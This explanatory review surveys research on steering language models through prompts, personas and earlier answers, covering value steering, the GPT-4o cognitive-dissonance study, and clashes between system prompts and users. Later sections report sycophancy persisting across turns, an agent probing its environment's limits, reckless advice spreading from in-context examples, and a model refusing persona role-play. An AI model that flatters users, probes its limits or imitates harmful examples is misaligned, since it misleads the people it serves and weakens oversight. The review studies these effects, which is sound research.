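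e^(θA) / (e^(θA) + e^(θB))

This is the sigmoid function again, applied to the difference between the two strengths. The researchers then rescaled the strengths to run from −10 to 10.

To score a new answer, a judge model (Gemma 3 27B) ranks it among five texts whose scores are already known. The judge repeats this three times in all, with different texts, and the answer gets the score that best explains the three rankings. The steering gain is the score of the steered answer minus the score of the default answer. If a model's default answer scored 5 for benevolence and its answer under −2 scored −3, the gain would be −8. Human judges agreed with the pairwise rankings 85% of the time, which is decent for something this hard to measure. Each value has its own scale, so a gain of 4 on hedonism isn't the same amount as a gain of 4 on security.

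The ten models fell into three groups:

| Steerability | Models | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet | Little movement, especially away from a value |
| Moderate | Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Mistral 3.1 | Clear movement towards a value, less away from it |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 | Large movement both ways |

In the weak group, even a prompt to strongly reject benevolence left the average score near its default. Kim and colleagues also replaced the description with three sample statements from an imaginary user, and the model had to infer the user's values from them. The models kept the same order, but the largest shifts became smaller. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from these groups about where the current Claude or Gemini would fall.

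The size of the shift varied as much between values as between models. Conformity and several of the moral foundations hardly moved. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt called for more of them but fell little when it called for less. Many others moved both ways. Security moved mostly downwards because the models' default answers already supported it strongly, much as Llama's default gift left little room for a "generous" prompt to increase it.

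Prompting models to reject conformity worked better when the prompt named its two components, conformity to rules and conformity in personal relations. On one set of questions, asking models directly to reject conformity left their average score at 4.7, well on the supportive side. When the prompt rejected the two components instead, the average fell to −1.7. The models could evidently write answers that opposed conformity, but the abstract description had failed to elicit them.

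Real system prompts often list several traits, and the traits compete. When Kim and colleagues requested five values at different strengths, the one at +2 dominated the answer. Requests to reject a value mostly weakened it without reversing it. The effects of two similar values added up roughly as requested, while opposed values traded off against each other. A model given a long character description may therefore show mainly the positive trait that the description emphasizes most.

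These scores measure how strongly an answer expresses a value, which can differ from what the model chooses. When prompted to strongly reject the well-being of people close to it, Qwen3 gave the money to charity. It reasoned that its loved ones would disapprove of selfishness and that its values required it to act against their interests. The answer plainly expresses the persona, but someone who recorded only the donation would conclude that steering had failed.

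### When the persona has no bearing on the choice

Phrases about unity changed choices in the public goods game a lot, but personas affected that game least often in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The study gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models personas based on roles, such as a man, a mathematician or a person of a certain age or education. Across five decisions in four games, a persona made a statistically significant difference in 100 of 280 comparisons. The share was 12.5% for contributions to the public pool and 51.8% for the lowest offer a player would accept in an ultimatum game.

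The two results are consistent if a sentence affects a choice only when it is relevant to that choice. "Caring for each other" clearly favours contributing to a shared fund, whereas being a mathematician doesn't favour any particular choice. Occupations made a difference more often than the other personas did (48.3% against 26.3%), perhaps because their prompts also listed the job's tasks.

These percentages count every significant difference, regardless of size. By default, GPT-4o accepted an offer of $1 in all 100 runs of the ultimatum game, so even a small change there would count as significant.

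Wang and colleagues also tested whether personas make models less consistent. They had each model divide a budget 25 times at different prices and calculated how closely its choices fitted a single set of preferences. None of 112 comparisons showed an effect of persona. The two larger models were already almost perfectly consistent. Llama-3.1-8B was less consistent, but personas didn't change its consistency either. This is probably another case of a sentence with no bearing on the task, since being a mathematician or a woman is no reason to make contradictory choices.

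Judgements of fairness are similarly stable. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, a share of a pirate treasure and asked whether it was acceptable. The models most often accepted divisions in which nobody would prefer another pirate's share, and accepted divisions with weaker fairness guarantees less often. Changing the persona didn't change this order. A persona could still make a model more or less demanding overall, so the finding doesn't contradict the large shifts in the money task.

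### Does post-training cause the resistance?

Post-training is an obvious suspect when a model won't play a selfish or cruel character. In theory, it can produce resistance in a simple way. Reward training usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model. The ideal result for any two answers to a prompt is then

log-odds after training = log-odds before + β × (difference in reward)

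where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and training adds 4 to the log-odds of the kind one, which raises its probability to 98%. If training adds the same amount when a persona is present, a sentence worth 3 in the other direction still leaves the kind answer at 73%. The sentence is as strong as before, but it has further to push.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual freedom over group loyalty. The questions were everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. As training went on, the researchers measured which side each model took by default and whether it could still take the other side when explicitly prompted to.

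The default shifted almost immediately. The ability to take the other side started high but declined with further training, including on topics left out of the training. This decline was larger when the penalty was weaker.

A stronger default explains only part of why the models became harder to steer. When Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers expressed a given side, the models failed on most of the questions where steering had also failed. Only a small share of the steering failures were cases where the models recognised the side but didn't follow it. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly left the new default in place, so a model can have a firm default and still be easy to steer.

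This experiment shows that post-training can cause resistance, but its training was deliberately one-sided, while commercial models go through a mixture of many kinds. The two weakly steerable models in *VALUEFLOW* also resisted in different ways. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of loved ones, saying this could normalise harmful attitudes. It refused especially often on benevolence and universalism, which looks like an effect of safety training. Phi-4 rarely refused on those values. When asked the same charity question, it suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. It may have failed to recognise what the persona called for, or it may have a trained habit of balance, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

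A more direct test would give the same prompts to one model at each stage of its training. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) ran a similar test on published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo 3, but it steered the model's internal activations instead of its context. The base model didn't respond to the steering at all, perhaps because it couldn't follow instructions. In the chat branch, the steering score fell from 1.8 after the first stage of post-training to 0.3 at the end. In the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. If prompts behave similarly, post-training first makes a model steerable, and later stages can make it more or less so, depending on the kind of training.

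## Does what a model has already said bind what it says next?

A model's own earlier answers may steer it, as can text written by someone else, such as a system prompt that calls it generous. In a long conversation, the model has written most of the text under the assistant's label. If it has just argued for one side, refused a request or flattered the user, it may therefore lean the same way in its next answer.

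In the best-known test of this, GPT-4o wrote essays about Vladimir Putin. Lehr and colleagues ran the first of their two studies on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off. They asked for a positive essay in 50 chats, a negative one in another 50, and, as a control, an essay on the normal distribution (the bell curve) in 50 more. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and had it rate Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. GPT-4o's ratings varied from day to day and from account to account, so the researchers always ran all three kinds of chat in the same account on the same day.

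Telling the model to disregard the essay didn't work. Its ratings were still higher than the control group's after a positive essay (d = 2.16) and lower after a negative one (d = 1.80). According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after a positive essay than after a negative one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Those are large differences for an essay of about 600 words. Essays about Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, had the same effect.

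Some of this may be flattery. A user who requests praise of Putin might well like him, and a model could adjust its ratings to match. The researchers added the instruction to ignore the essay because they worried about this, but it may not fully solve the problem, since the request for praise is still in the context.

### Why choice matters in the human experiment

In what psychologists call an induced compliance experiment, a student who opposes higher tuition fees might write arguments in favour of them and then report an opinion on fees. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to have acted against their beliefs, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief.

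In theory, an order to write the essay spoils the effect because it gives the student an excuse: "I only wrote it because they told me to." Early experiments varied the excuse by paying people a lot or a little. Later ones ordered some participants to write the essay and reminded others that they were free to refuse. The experimenter tells the free participants there are already enough essays on the other side, so that they don't all write what they already believe. The classic finding is that people who feel they chose to write the essay change their opinion more.

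Lehr and colleagues copied this in their second study, with 900 chats. In half the prompts, they told GPT-4o it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, they demanded the essay. They predicted that being given a choice would make no difference to a machine.

It did make a difference. In the table, zero is the average rating across all chats, and one unit is one standard deviation of the ratings.

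| | Essay ordered | Choice offered |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After a control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After a negative essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. It worked about equally in both directions, adding 0.29 to the effect of a positive essay and 0.27 to the effect of a negative one, each measured against the matching control group. Without that comparison, the effect on the negative side looks small, because offering a choice also raised ratings slightly in the control group. That unadjusted effect wasn't quite significant when the analysis used only the model's numerical ratings and left out its written verdicts.

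The researchers call these effects enormous by human standards, but a d from repeated runs of one model isn't really comparable with a d from many different people. It is more useful to compare the conditions within the table, where an order alone produced three quarters of the gap that appeared with a choice, so most of the shift has nothing to do with choice.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether choice had an effect because GPT-4o wrote better essays when the prompt offered one, and better essays had more influence on its ratings of Putin. They had Claude 3.5 score all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Adjusting for those scores barely reduced the effect of choice, so essay quality is an unlikely explanation, as far as four scores can capture it. The prompt could still have affected the ratings directly, because the words that offered the choice were still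 in the context when the model rated Putin.

### When 39 laboratories repeated the human experiment

The human finding that GPT-4o seems to mirror is in doubt. It rests on small experiments, such as one from 1983 with ten people in each group and an effect size of d = 2.40. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with better controls, recruiting 4,898 students in 19 countries.

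In most of the laboratories, the students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising tuition fees. The experimenter told one group to begin. Students in a second group heard that taking part was completely up to them, agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that a university committee might look into.

The reminder made the second group feel freer to decline than the first (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale), but it had no effect on their opinions. Support for higher fees averaged 2.60 out of 9 among students with a choice and 2.66 among those without (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier meta-analyses had put the typical effect in such experiments at 0.5 to 0.8. Writing the essay did have a small effect, since the group that wrote about other policies averaged 2.14 (d = 0.26 against the students with a choice).

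The students' feelings didn't fit the theory well either. Those who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. But among the free essay writers, the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favourable to higher fees, whereas according to the theory, discomfort drives the change. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

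Critics, including Eddie Harmon-Jones, who is also an author of the Putin study, pointed out that the students under orders still felt moderately free, so they may also have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that participants under orders had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, whose authors all took their results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more. But this could be because students who strongly opposed higher fees both felt less free when writing in favour of them and were harder to persuade.

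The older evidence is also weak. The 104 earlier studies that Sleegers and colleagues collected averaged about 17 people per condition, but detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take 86 per condition. Choice may still matter when people feel truly coerced, but the current best estimate is that it makes little or no difference in this experiment.

So GPT-4o showed an effect of choice that thousands of students didn't. One possible reason is that the model learned the effect from descriptions of it, in which case its behavior resembles the psychological literature more than it resembles people's behavior. Steven Lehr told Harvard that cognitive dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way group biases are. But the classic experiments appear in most psychology textbooks, and GPT-4o's training data very likely included many accounts of them.

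GPT-4o's response to orders is also more like people's than Lehr and colleagues thought. Its ratings shifted even when the prompt ordered it to write the essay, which they considered unusual by human standards. But in the large replication, people's opinions shifted just as much when they were ordered to write as when they had a choice.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Lehr and colleagues accept that a positive essay in the context might make later text more positive because of how language models predict text. But they argue that this effect should be the same whether or not the prompt offers a choice. Because offering a choice did make a difference, they conclude that GPT-4o has developed a "functional analog" of the human sense of self.

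Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject that inference. They argue that an experiment can't rule out context as a rival explanation, because everything a language model does depends on its context. Arbitrary changes to a prompt, even to its formatting, can change the answers dramatically, and none of those effects requires anything like a self. They see no evidence in the Putin study that the effect of choice is different.

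They also tested whether the model had to write the essay itself for the ratings to move. They repeated the first study three times, with the user's message supplying the essay in some of the conversations. One rerun used the chat website, another used OpenAI's API, and the third put the whole exchange into a single text, with tags showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. In all three, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

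This is good evidence that an essay can shift the ratings even when the model didn't write it. None of the reruns varied choice, so they provide no evidence about its effect. The model's own essays could still have had a larger effect, since finding an effect in both conditions doesn't show that the effects were equal.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had only ever claimed that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also presented new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence from the reruns. In the original paper, they did deny that the results indicate consciousness. But they also wrote of "kernels of a human-like motivational drive" towards consistency, which is a stronger claim than mimicry. The main evidence for that stronger claim is the effect of choice.

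### A simpler explanation of the choice effect

The effect of choice doesn't require such a drive if the model treats the conversation as evidence about who is speaking. A request weakens this evidence, as it does for the insecure code that Marks and colleagues describe. An order to write an essay fully explains why the essay was written. A polite preference explains it less well, so the essay is stronger evidence about the speaker.

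Suppose, for illustration, that one speaker in five admires Putin and the rest are critics. If the user orders a positive essay, everyone writes one, so the chance that the writer of a positive essay is an admirer stays at 20%. If the user only prefers a positive essay, suppose 80% of admirers write one but only 40% of critics do. Admirers are then twice as likely as critics to write a positive essay, so the odds that its writer is an admirer rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or from 20% to 33%.

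A model that predicts text in this way would rate Putin more highly after the chosen essay even if it felt no discomfort and had no wish to be consistent. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, an old account of human attitude change, similarly holds that people infer their opinions partly from what they see themselves do.

The calculation can't explain the larger part of the shift, which appeared even when the prompt ordered the model to write the essay. That part probably comes from the essay's content. When the model rates Putin, its context already contains several hundred words of praise or blame, and the reruns by Cummins and colleagues suggest that such text has an effect regardless of who wrote it.

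The second study does show that GPT-4o's ratings depended on how the essay came about as well as on which side it took. This matters for anyone who steers a model through its own earlier answers, because an answer that the user demanded may have less influence on what the model says next than one it seemed to volunteer. The result isn't evidence that the model has a self. The two prompts also differed in wording and politeness, and either could have contributed.

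A cleaner test would put the same essay into every conversation and change only its stated origin: the user told the model to write it, the model chose to write it, or another person chose to write it. If another person's choice increased the shift as much as the model's own, we wouldn't need to suppose that the model has a self to explain the increase.

### Does one refusal lead to another?

A single short answer could work like an essay on a smaller scale, making another answer of the same kind more likely. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three behaviours: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal.

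The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B questions from six existing datasets, two for each behaviour. Each model had 100 conversations of 20 turns on each dataset, and each question resembled the one before it. A program labelled every answer by searching for specific words and phrases. The researchers checked 900 answers by hand and found that about 6.5% were mislabelled.

After this labelling, a conversation is just a sequence of yeses and noes. Simhi and colleagues treat it as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. With two states, two probabilities describe the whole process, and their sum measures persistence:

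T = P(yes after yes) + P(no after no)

If the model's last answer doesn't affect its next one, a yes is equally likely after a yes or a no, and T is 1. When T is above 1, the model tends to repeat its last answer.

On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse, the three models on average refused 90% of the time after a refusal. After complying, they complied again 67% of the time and refused the other 33%. T is therefore 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Applying these probabilities repeatedly shows how long a single answer would matter:

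| Questions later | Chance of refusing if the model refused at the start | Chance of refusing if it complied at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 78% | 72% |

The gap starts at 57 percentage points, and each further question multiplies it by T − 1, or 0.57. After five questions it is down to 6 points. In this simple model, a refusal has a strong effect on the next answer but hardly any on the fifth. The effect lasts somewhat longer in real conversations, where the researchers found that the second-last and third-last answers also had some influence of their own, though much less than the last one.

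A high chance of repetition isn't enough to show persistence. On Natural Questions, one of the two factual collections, the models hallucinated 74% of the time after a hallucination, but they also hallucinated 62% of the time after a correct answer. The 74% rate was high mostly because the questions were hard, and T was only 1.13.

### How much of the persistence comes from the questions?

By this measure, refusal is the hardest behaviour to leave, with a T of 1.57 on one collection and 1.59 on the other. But the researchers arranged the questions by similarity, and similar questions tend to get similar answers. Ten requests in a row about making bombs would produce a run of refusals even from a model that had no access to its earlier answers.

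When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that earlier answers influence later ones only when a conversation is coherent. The result is equally consistent with the questions having caused much of the persistence.

A further test helps to separate the two. The researchers held the question fixed and compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers according to what the model had done just before. The last column of this table is again the sum of the two probabilities, with one value for each collection.

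| Behaviour | T with similar questions (three models) | T with the question held fixed (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| Hallucination | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.03 and 1.03 |

All six values stay above 1, so earlier answers seem to matter. But refusal loses most of its persistence, and sycophancy now appears at least as persistent. The last column comes from one small model and a limited set of questions, so it isn't enough to rank the behaviors. Still, it suggests that the large figures for refusal came more from similar requests than from the model's earlier refusals.

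GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed little persistence in hallucination, with T between 1.02 and 1.14. For sycophancy, T was 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Opus when the user suggested the correct answer, but 1.05 and 0.99 when the user suggested a wrong one. Going along with one mistake therefore made these models hardly any more likely to go along with the next. The researchers left out refusal because the companies' filters can block a request before the model answers it.

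### The angle between two states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of persistence inside the three open models. They recorded each model's activations at the first token of every answer, 85% of the way through the layers. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations separately for answers that showed it and answers that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination.

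Larger angles went with more persistence. Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation between the angle and T was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations turned through only 77% of the full angle on average, as if part of the earlier state remained. The researchers describe this as a geometric trap, in which changing behaviour is harder when the two states are further apart.

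The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it might seem. The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so they largely repeat one observation, that refusal scores high on both measures and hallucination low on both. The researchers also didn't change the activations to test whether a smaller angle would make a model switch more easily.

Their own shuffled conversations are the best reason for doubt. Changing the topic left the angles about as large as before, but the persistence mostly disappeared, so a large angle can't be enough to make a model's behavior persist. It may only reflect that the network represents refusing as clearly distinct from complying, which earlier research had already found.

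## Does the effect survive changes of wording, position and model?

A steering effect is robust if conveying the same disposition in another way produces the same shift. In the money task, a researcher could reword "You are generous" as "You like to share what you have", move it from the system prompt to a user turn, or replace it with ten examples of generous answers. The researcher could also run any of these versions on another model. If the shift disappears or reverses under these changes, the first result is evidence only about one sentence in one model.

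The effect of rewording is hard to test because no two phrasings mean exactly the same thing. A "charitable" player might reasonably give more than a "fair-minded" one, so a model that treats them differently isn't necessarily unreliable. A fair standard is that the steering effect should keep the same direction and its size should stay within a range narrow enough to be useful.

### Six ways to tell a model who is asking

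The largest comparisons of ways to convey a persona concern the user's persona, so they test steering only indirectly. To find out whether a chatbot advises men and women differently, researchers have to let the model know who is asking. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this. Four gave the user a typical name or stated the attribute outright, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, written by real people in one case and by a language model in the other. Seven models then answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as health, salaries, politics and everyday moral disputes.

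Answers under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.68 to 0.88 for answers from any two models. Much of the agreement between cues probably comes from the questions. A model that tells nearly everyone with chest pain to see a doctor will do so whatever information it has about the user, and this raises the correlation between cues.

The choice of cue mattered much more for differences between groups, which bias studies set out to measure. Weeber and colleagues tested each cue on 24 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute (gender, ethnicity or age). Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in 1 of the 24, real earlier conversations in 9, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. So a researcher could conclude that these models treat groups nearly alike or that they usually treat them differently, depending on the cue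 used.

Real conversations are the closest of the six cues to ordinary use, and no other cue reliably reproduced their results. Real conversations made a difference in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same pattern in only two of them. Explicit statements may have a larger effect because they are odd to write. A user who mentions being 60 before asking about a salary seems to want an answer that takes age into account.

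Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared how different cues to a demographic group shift a model's answers. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. From each answer they subtracted the answer to the same question without a cue, which removed the agreement that comes from the questions themselves. The shifts from different lists of names for the same group correlated at 0.99. Those from names and explicit statements correlated at 0.84, and those from earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with other kinds of cue. For questions rewritten in African American English, the correlation was only about 0.49.

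The same study also found that shifts for Black and White users under the same kind of cue correlated at 0.98, while shifts for the same group under different kinds of cue correlated at 0.66. Most of the shift therefore came from having a name, a note or an old conversation in the context, and very little came from the race it suggested. An experimenter who compared prompts containing a Black-sounding name with prompts containing no name would mistake a shift that almost any name produces for an effect of race.

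The direction of the bias also changed with the cue. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite results for which race got the higher figure or the more favourable reply. The result of a study with a single cue would have differed from the majority result across cues about a third of the time.

This is partly because some cues barely convey the persona. When Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit statements, 9% to 36% of the time from names, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. Cues also carry other features, such as longer sentences or a more casual tone. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its advice than in the other two models' advice. Similarly, the length,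 tone or vocabulary of ten generous answers could shift a model's next answer without the model inferring generosity.

Both groups advise against relying on one cue, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues. By that standard, most experiments on stated dispositions show only that one way of conveying a disposition works. Zhang and colleagues varied the sums and adjectives in their money task, which tests whether the effect survives a change of wording but not a change of cue.

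### Rewording the same persona

Researchers who want answers that reflect another culture often tell a model to answer in English as, say, a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared this shortcut with having the model answer in Korean and translating the answer. They tested twelve languages, with eight models giving advice on 600 problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues.

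The persona was a poor substitute for working in the other language. In one task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and trying something less direct. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English without the persona, 32.3% with the persona and 28.8% when they worked in the other language.

Won and Hu then tested three versions of the persona on 100 of the questions: "a native Korean speaker", one "who grew up using that language" and one "who currently uses that language". Of 17 features of style, 14 differed from the native-language answers in the same direction under all three versions, and the other three hadn't differed clearly before. Under each version, the answers also gave less practical guidance and were more confrontational than the native-language answers. The size of the differences varied with the wording. For example, the persona's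 advice was less attentive to people's feelings, but this gap was smaller with "currently uses".

This is a mild test, since the versions share most of their words. It also averaged over two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 E4B, and their results in the main experiment were very different:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation, native language | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| Confrontation, persona | 30.4% | 18.0% |
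| Practical guidance, native language | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Practical guidance, persona | −0.15 | −1.29 |

The guidance scores are in standardised units, relative to each model's advice in plain English. The persona made Claude more confrontational and Gemma less helpful, but it had little effect on Claude's helpfulness or on how confrontational Gemma was. Each of the two findings that held after rewording may therefore depend mainly on one model.

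Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using small open models and 57 attributes such as age, values and tolerance for risk. They measured an attribute's effect as the change in the log-odds of one answer over another when only that attribute changed. They checked how well effects measured under one wording predicted those under another. In all six models tested this way, reusing the old effects unchanged gave significantly worse predictions than adjusting them with data from the new wording. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often worsened predictions less. Zhou and colleagues conclude that persona effects are predictable but don't carry over reliably to new wording.

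Effects measured on one model gave useful but rough predictions of the effects on another. In the median case, the squared error of these predictions was 47% lower than that of assuming personas had no effect.

The text around a persona statement can matter even more than its wording. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full character profile, it kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. This drop, reported for base models, could be due to the length of the profile or the position of the sentence as much as to the other traits. A developer who tests "You are patient" alone may find that it no longer works in a page-long character description.

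Whether an effect survives rewording also depends on what the researcher measures. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested AI agents with instructions that left them free to act or gave them no goal. One model probed the limits of its environment in about three turns per run under the original wording, but almost never did under a rewording with the same meaning. Yet in 320 runs across four scenarios, neither model's overall type of outcome changed under any rewording, so the effect would have seemed robust to someone who measured only the outcome.

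### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

The same examples can also steer a model strongly or not at all, depending on how the context presents them. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrowly bad examples lead a model to behave badly on unrelated subjects. This happened with the model trained to write insecure code, and examples in the context can have a similar effect without any training.

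In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight answers containing reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They presented each set in two formats. The first showed the answers as example responses, each after the question that had prompted it, and ended with an open slot for the next response. The second showed the same answers as excerpts from documents to consult. Gemini then answered 64 questions, most of them on other topics, and another model judged whether its answers were harmful or otherwise badly misaligned.

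With ten different sets of financial advice, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned after the examples and 0.6% after the documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large after the researchers removed every question about money, danger, health or the law. Two people who labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from found the same pattern.

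The two versions differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed the presentation step by step, using one set of financial answers:

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Examples with an open slot for the next response | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
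| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The effect depended on whether the context presented the answers as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout made no difference by itself. Asking Gemini to continue in the documents' style wasn't enough either, since it produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained sound advice of the same length.

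Some of this is obedience, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that follows instructions will imitate bad advice when asked to. But the original examples had a large effect with no such request, only an open slot to fill.

The results partly fit the idea that context is evidence about who is speaking. A document is evidence about its author, and a negative example is evidence that the assistant does something else. On that view, the record of the assistant's own answers should be the best evidence, but it had almost no effect without a request to continue. Even when the researchers put the bad answers into real assistant turns, at most 4.8% of later answers were misaligned until the user asked for more of the same. Post-training may have taught these models that a bad answer about money is no reason to give a bad answer about friendship, even if the first answer is labelled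 as their own.

With the request in place, changing the source of the answers had a much larger effect on Grok 4.1 than on Gemini. When Liu and colleagues moved the bad financial answers from the assistant's turns into the output of a tool, such as a search program, Grok 4.1's rate fell from 35.2% to 1.0%, while Gemini's fell from 52.4% to 44.8%.

Many models didn't show the original gap between examples and documents. The gap was smaller in Grok 4.1 (10.9% against zero for finance) and weak in Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a quick screening, but it used only about 32 answers per condition and could easily have missed a rate of a few percent. Several older open models showed no consistent gap either.

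Adding many examples also weakened the effect in one test, although in Bigelow and colleagues' formula more examples can only strengthen a persona. Gemini gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time after two to eight financial examples, but only 8% after 64, and it refused more often as the context grew. This comes from a single series of examples, so the later ones may have been less persuasive. Still, it suggests that a model may eventually respond to a long run of bad examples with more caution.

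When Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the block of answers as untrusted evidence, the rate fell from 40–56% to zero, even though the user's message still asked the model to continue the pattern.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In that experiment the system message took precedence, but with other models and instructions it often doesn't. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in English or in Spanish, or in the past or the present tense. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, and used a program to check which one the model followed. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was one, the rate at which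 models followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%.

A model might follow the system prompt just because it comes first. The researchers therefore also put both instructions into one user message and recorded how often the first one won. The authority of the system prompt is then

authority = share following the system prompt − share following the first instruction in a single message

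Gemma-4-31B was 45 percentage points more likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt than at the start of the user's message. The difference was about 20 points for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B, and close to zero for two other Gemma models. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate place for a system prompt, and its software pastes the text into the user's turn. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B were 15 to 29 points less likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt than at the start of the user's message.

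Forceful wording helped only when the model already gave the system prompt some authority. Describing the system instruction as locked and absolute raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's.

The researchers also found that a model that usually sides with the user still represents which of the conflicting instructions it will follow before it writes anything. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted this with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing only which instructions and wordings were in the prompt gave 80%, because the model nearly always resolves certain conflicts the same way. The remaining 17 points must come from something else in the activations. Two other models gave similar results.

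Changing the outcome was harder than predicting it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the probes' directions and added the result to Llama's activations. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%, although it barely changed in two of the eight arrangements. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance only to 16%.

These conflicts are about format and style, which usually allow no compromise, whereas dispositions can blend. A model with a system prompt that calls it selfish and a user who calls it generous could give the stranger $30. Even so, the low figure for Llama-3.1-8B matters here, because this is the model that became much stingier with "selfish" in its system prompt. Nothing in that conversation contradicted the word, and a contrary word from the user might well have undone its effect.

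The evidence is mixed on how position matters when cues don't conflict. Weeber and colleagues found that cues in the user's message had more effect than cues in the system prompt, and they think this is because the message is closer to the question. They also cite an earlier study that found the opposite. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests that a text's authority over a model depends on how early it comes as well as on its label, which would explain why swapping the system and user labels often has no effect.

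### A protocol for testing robustness

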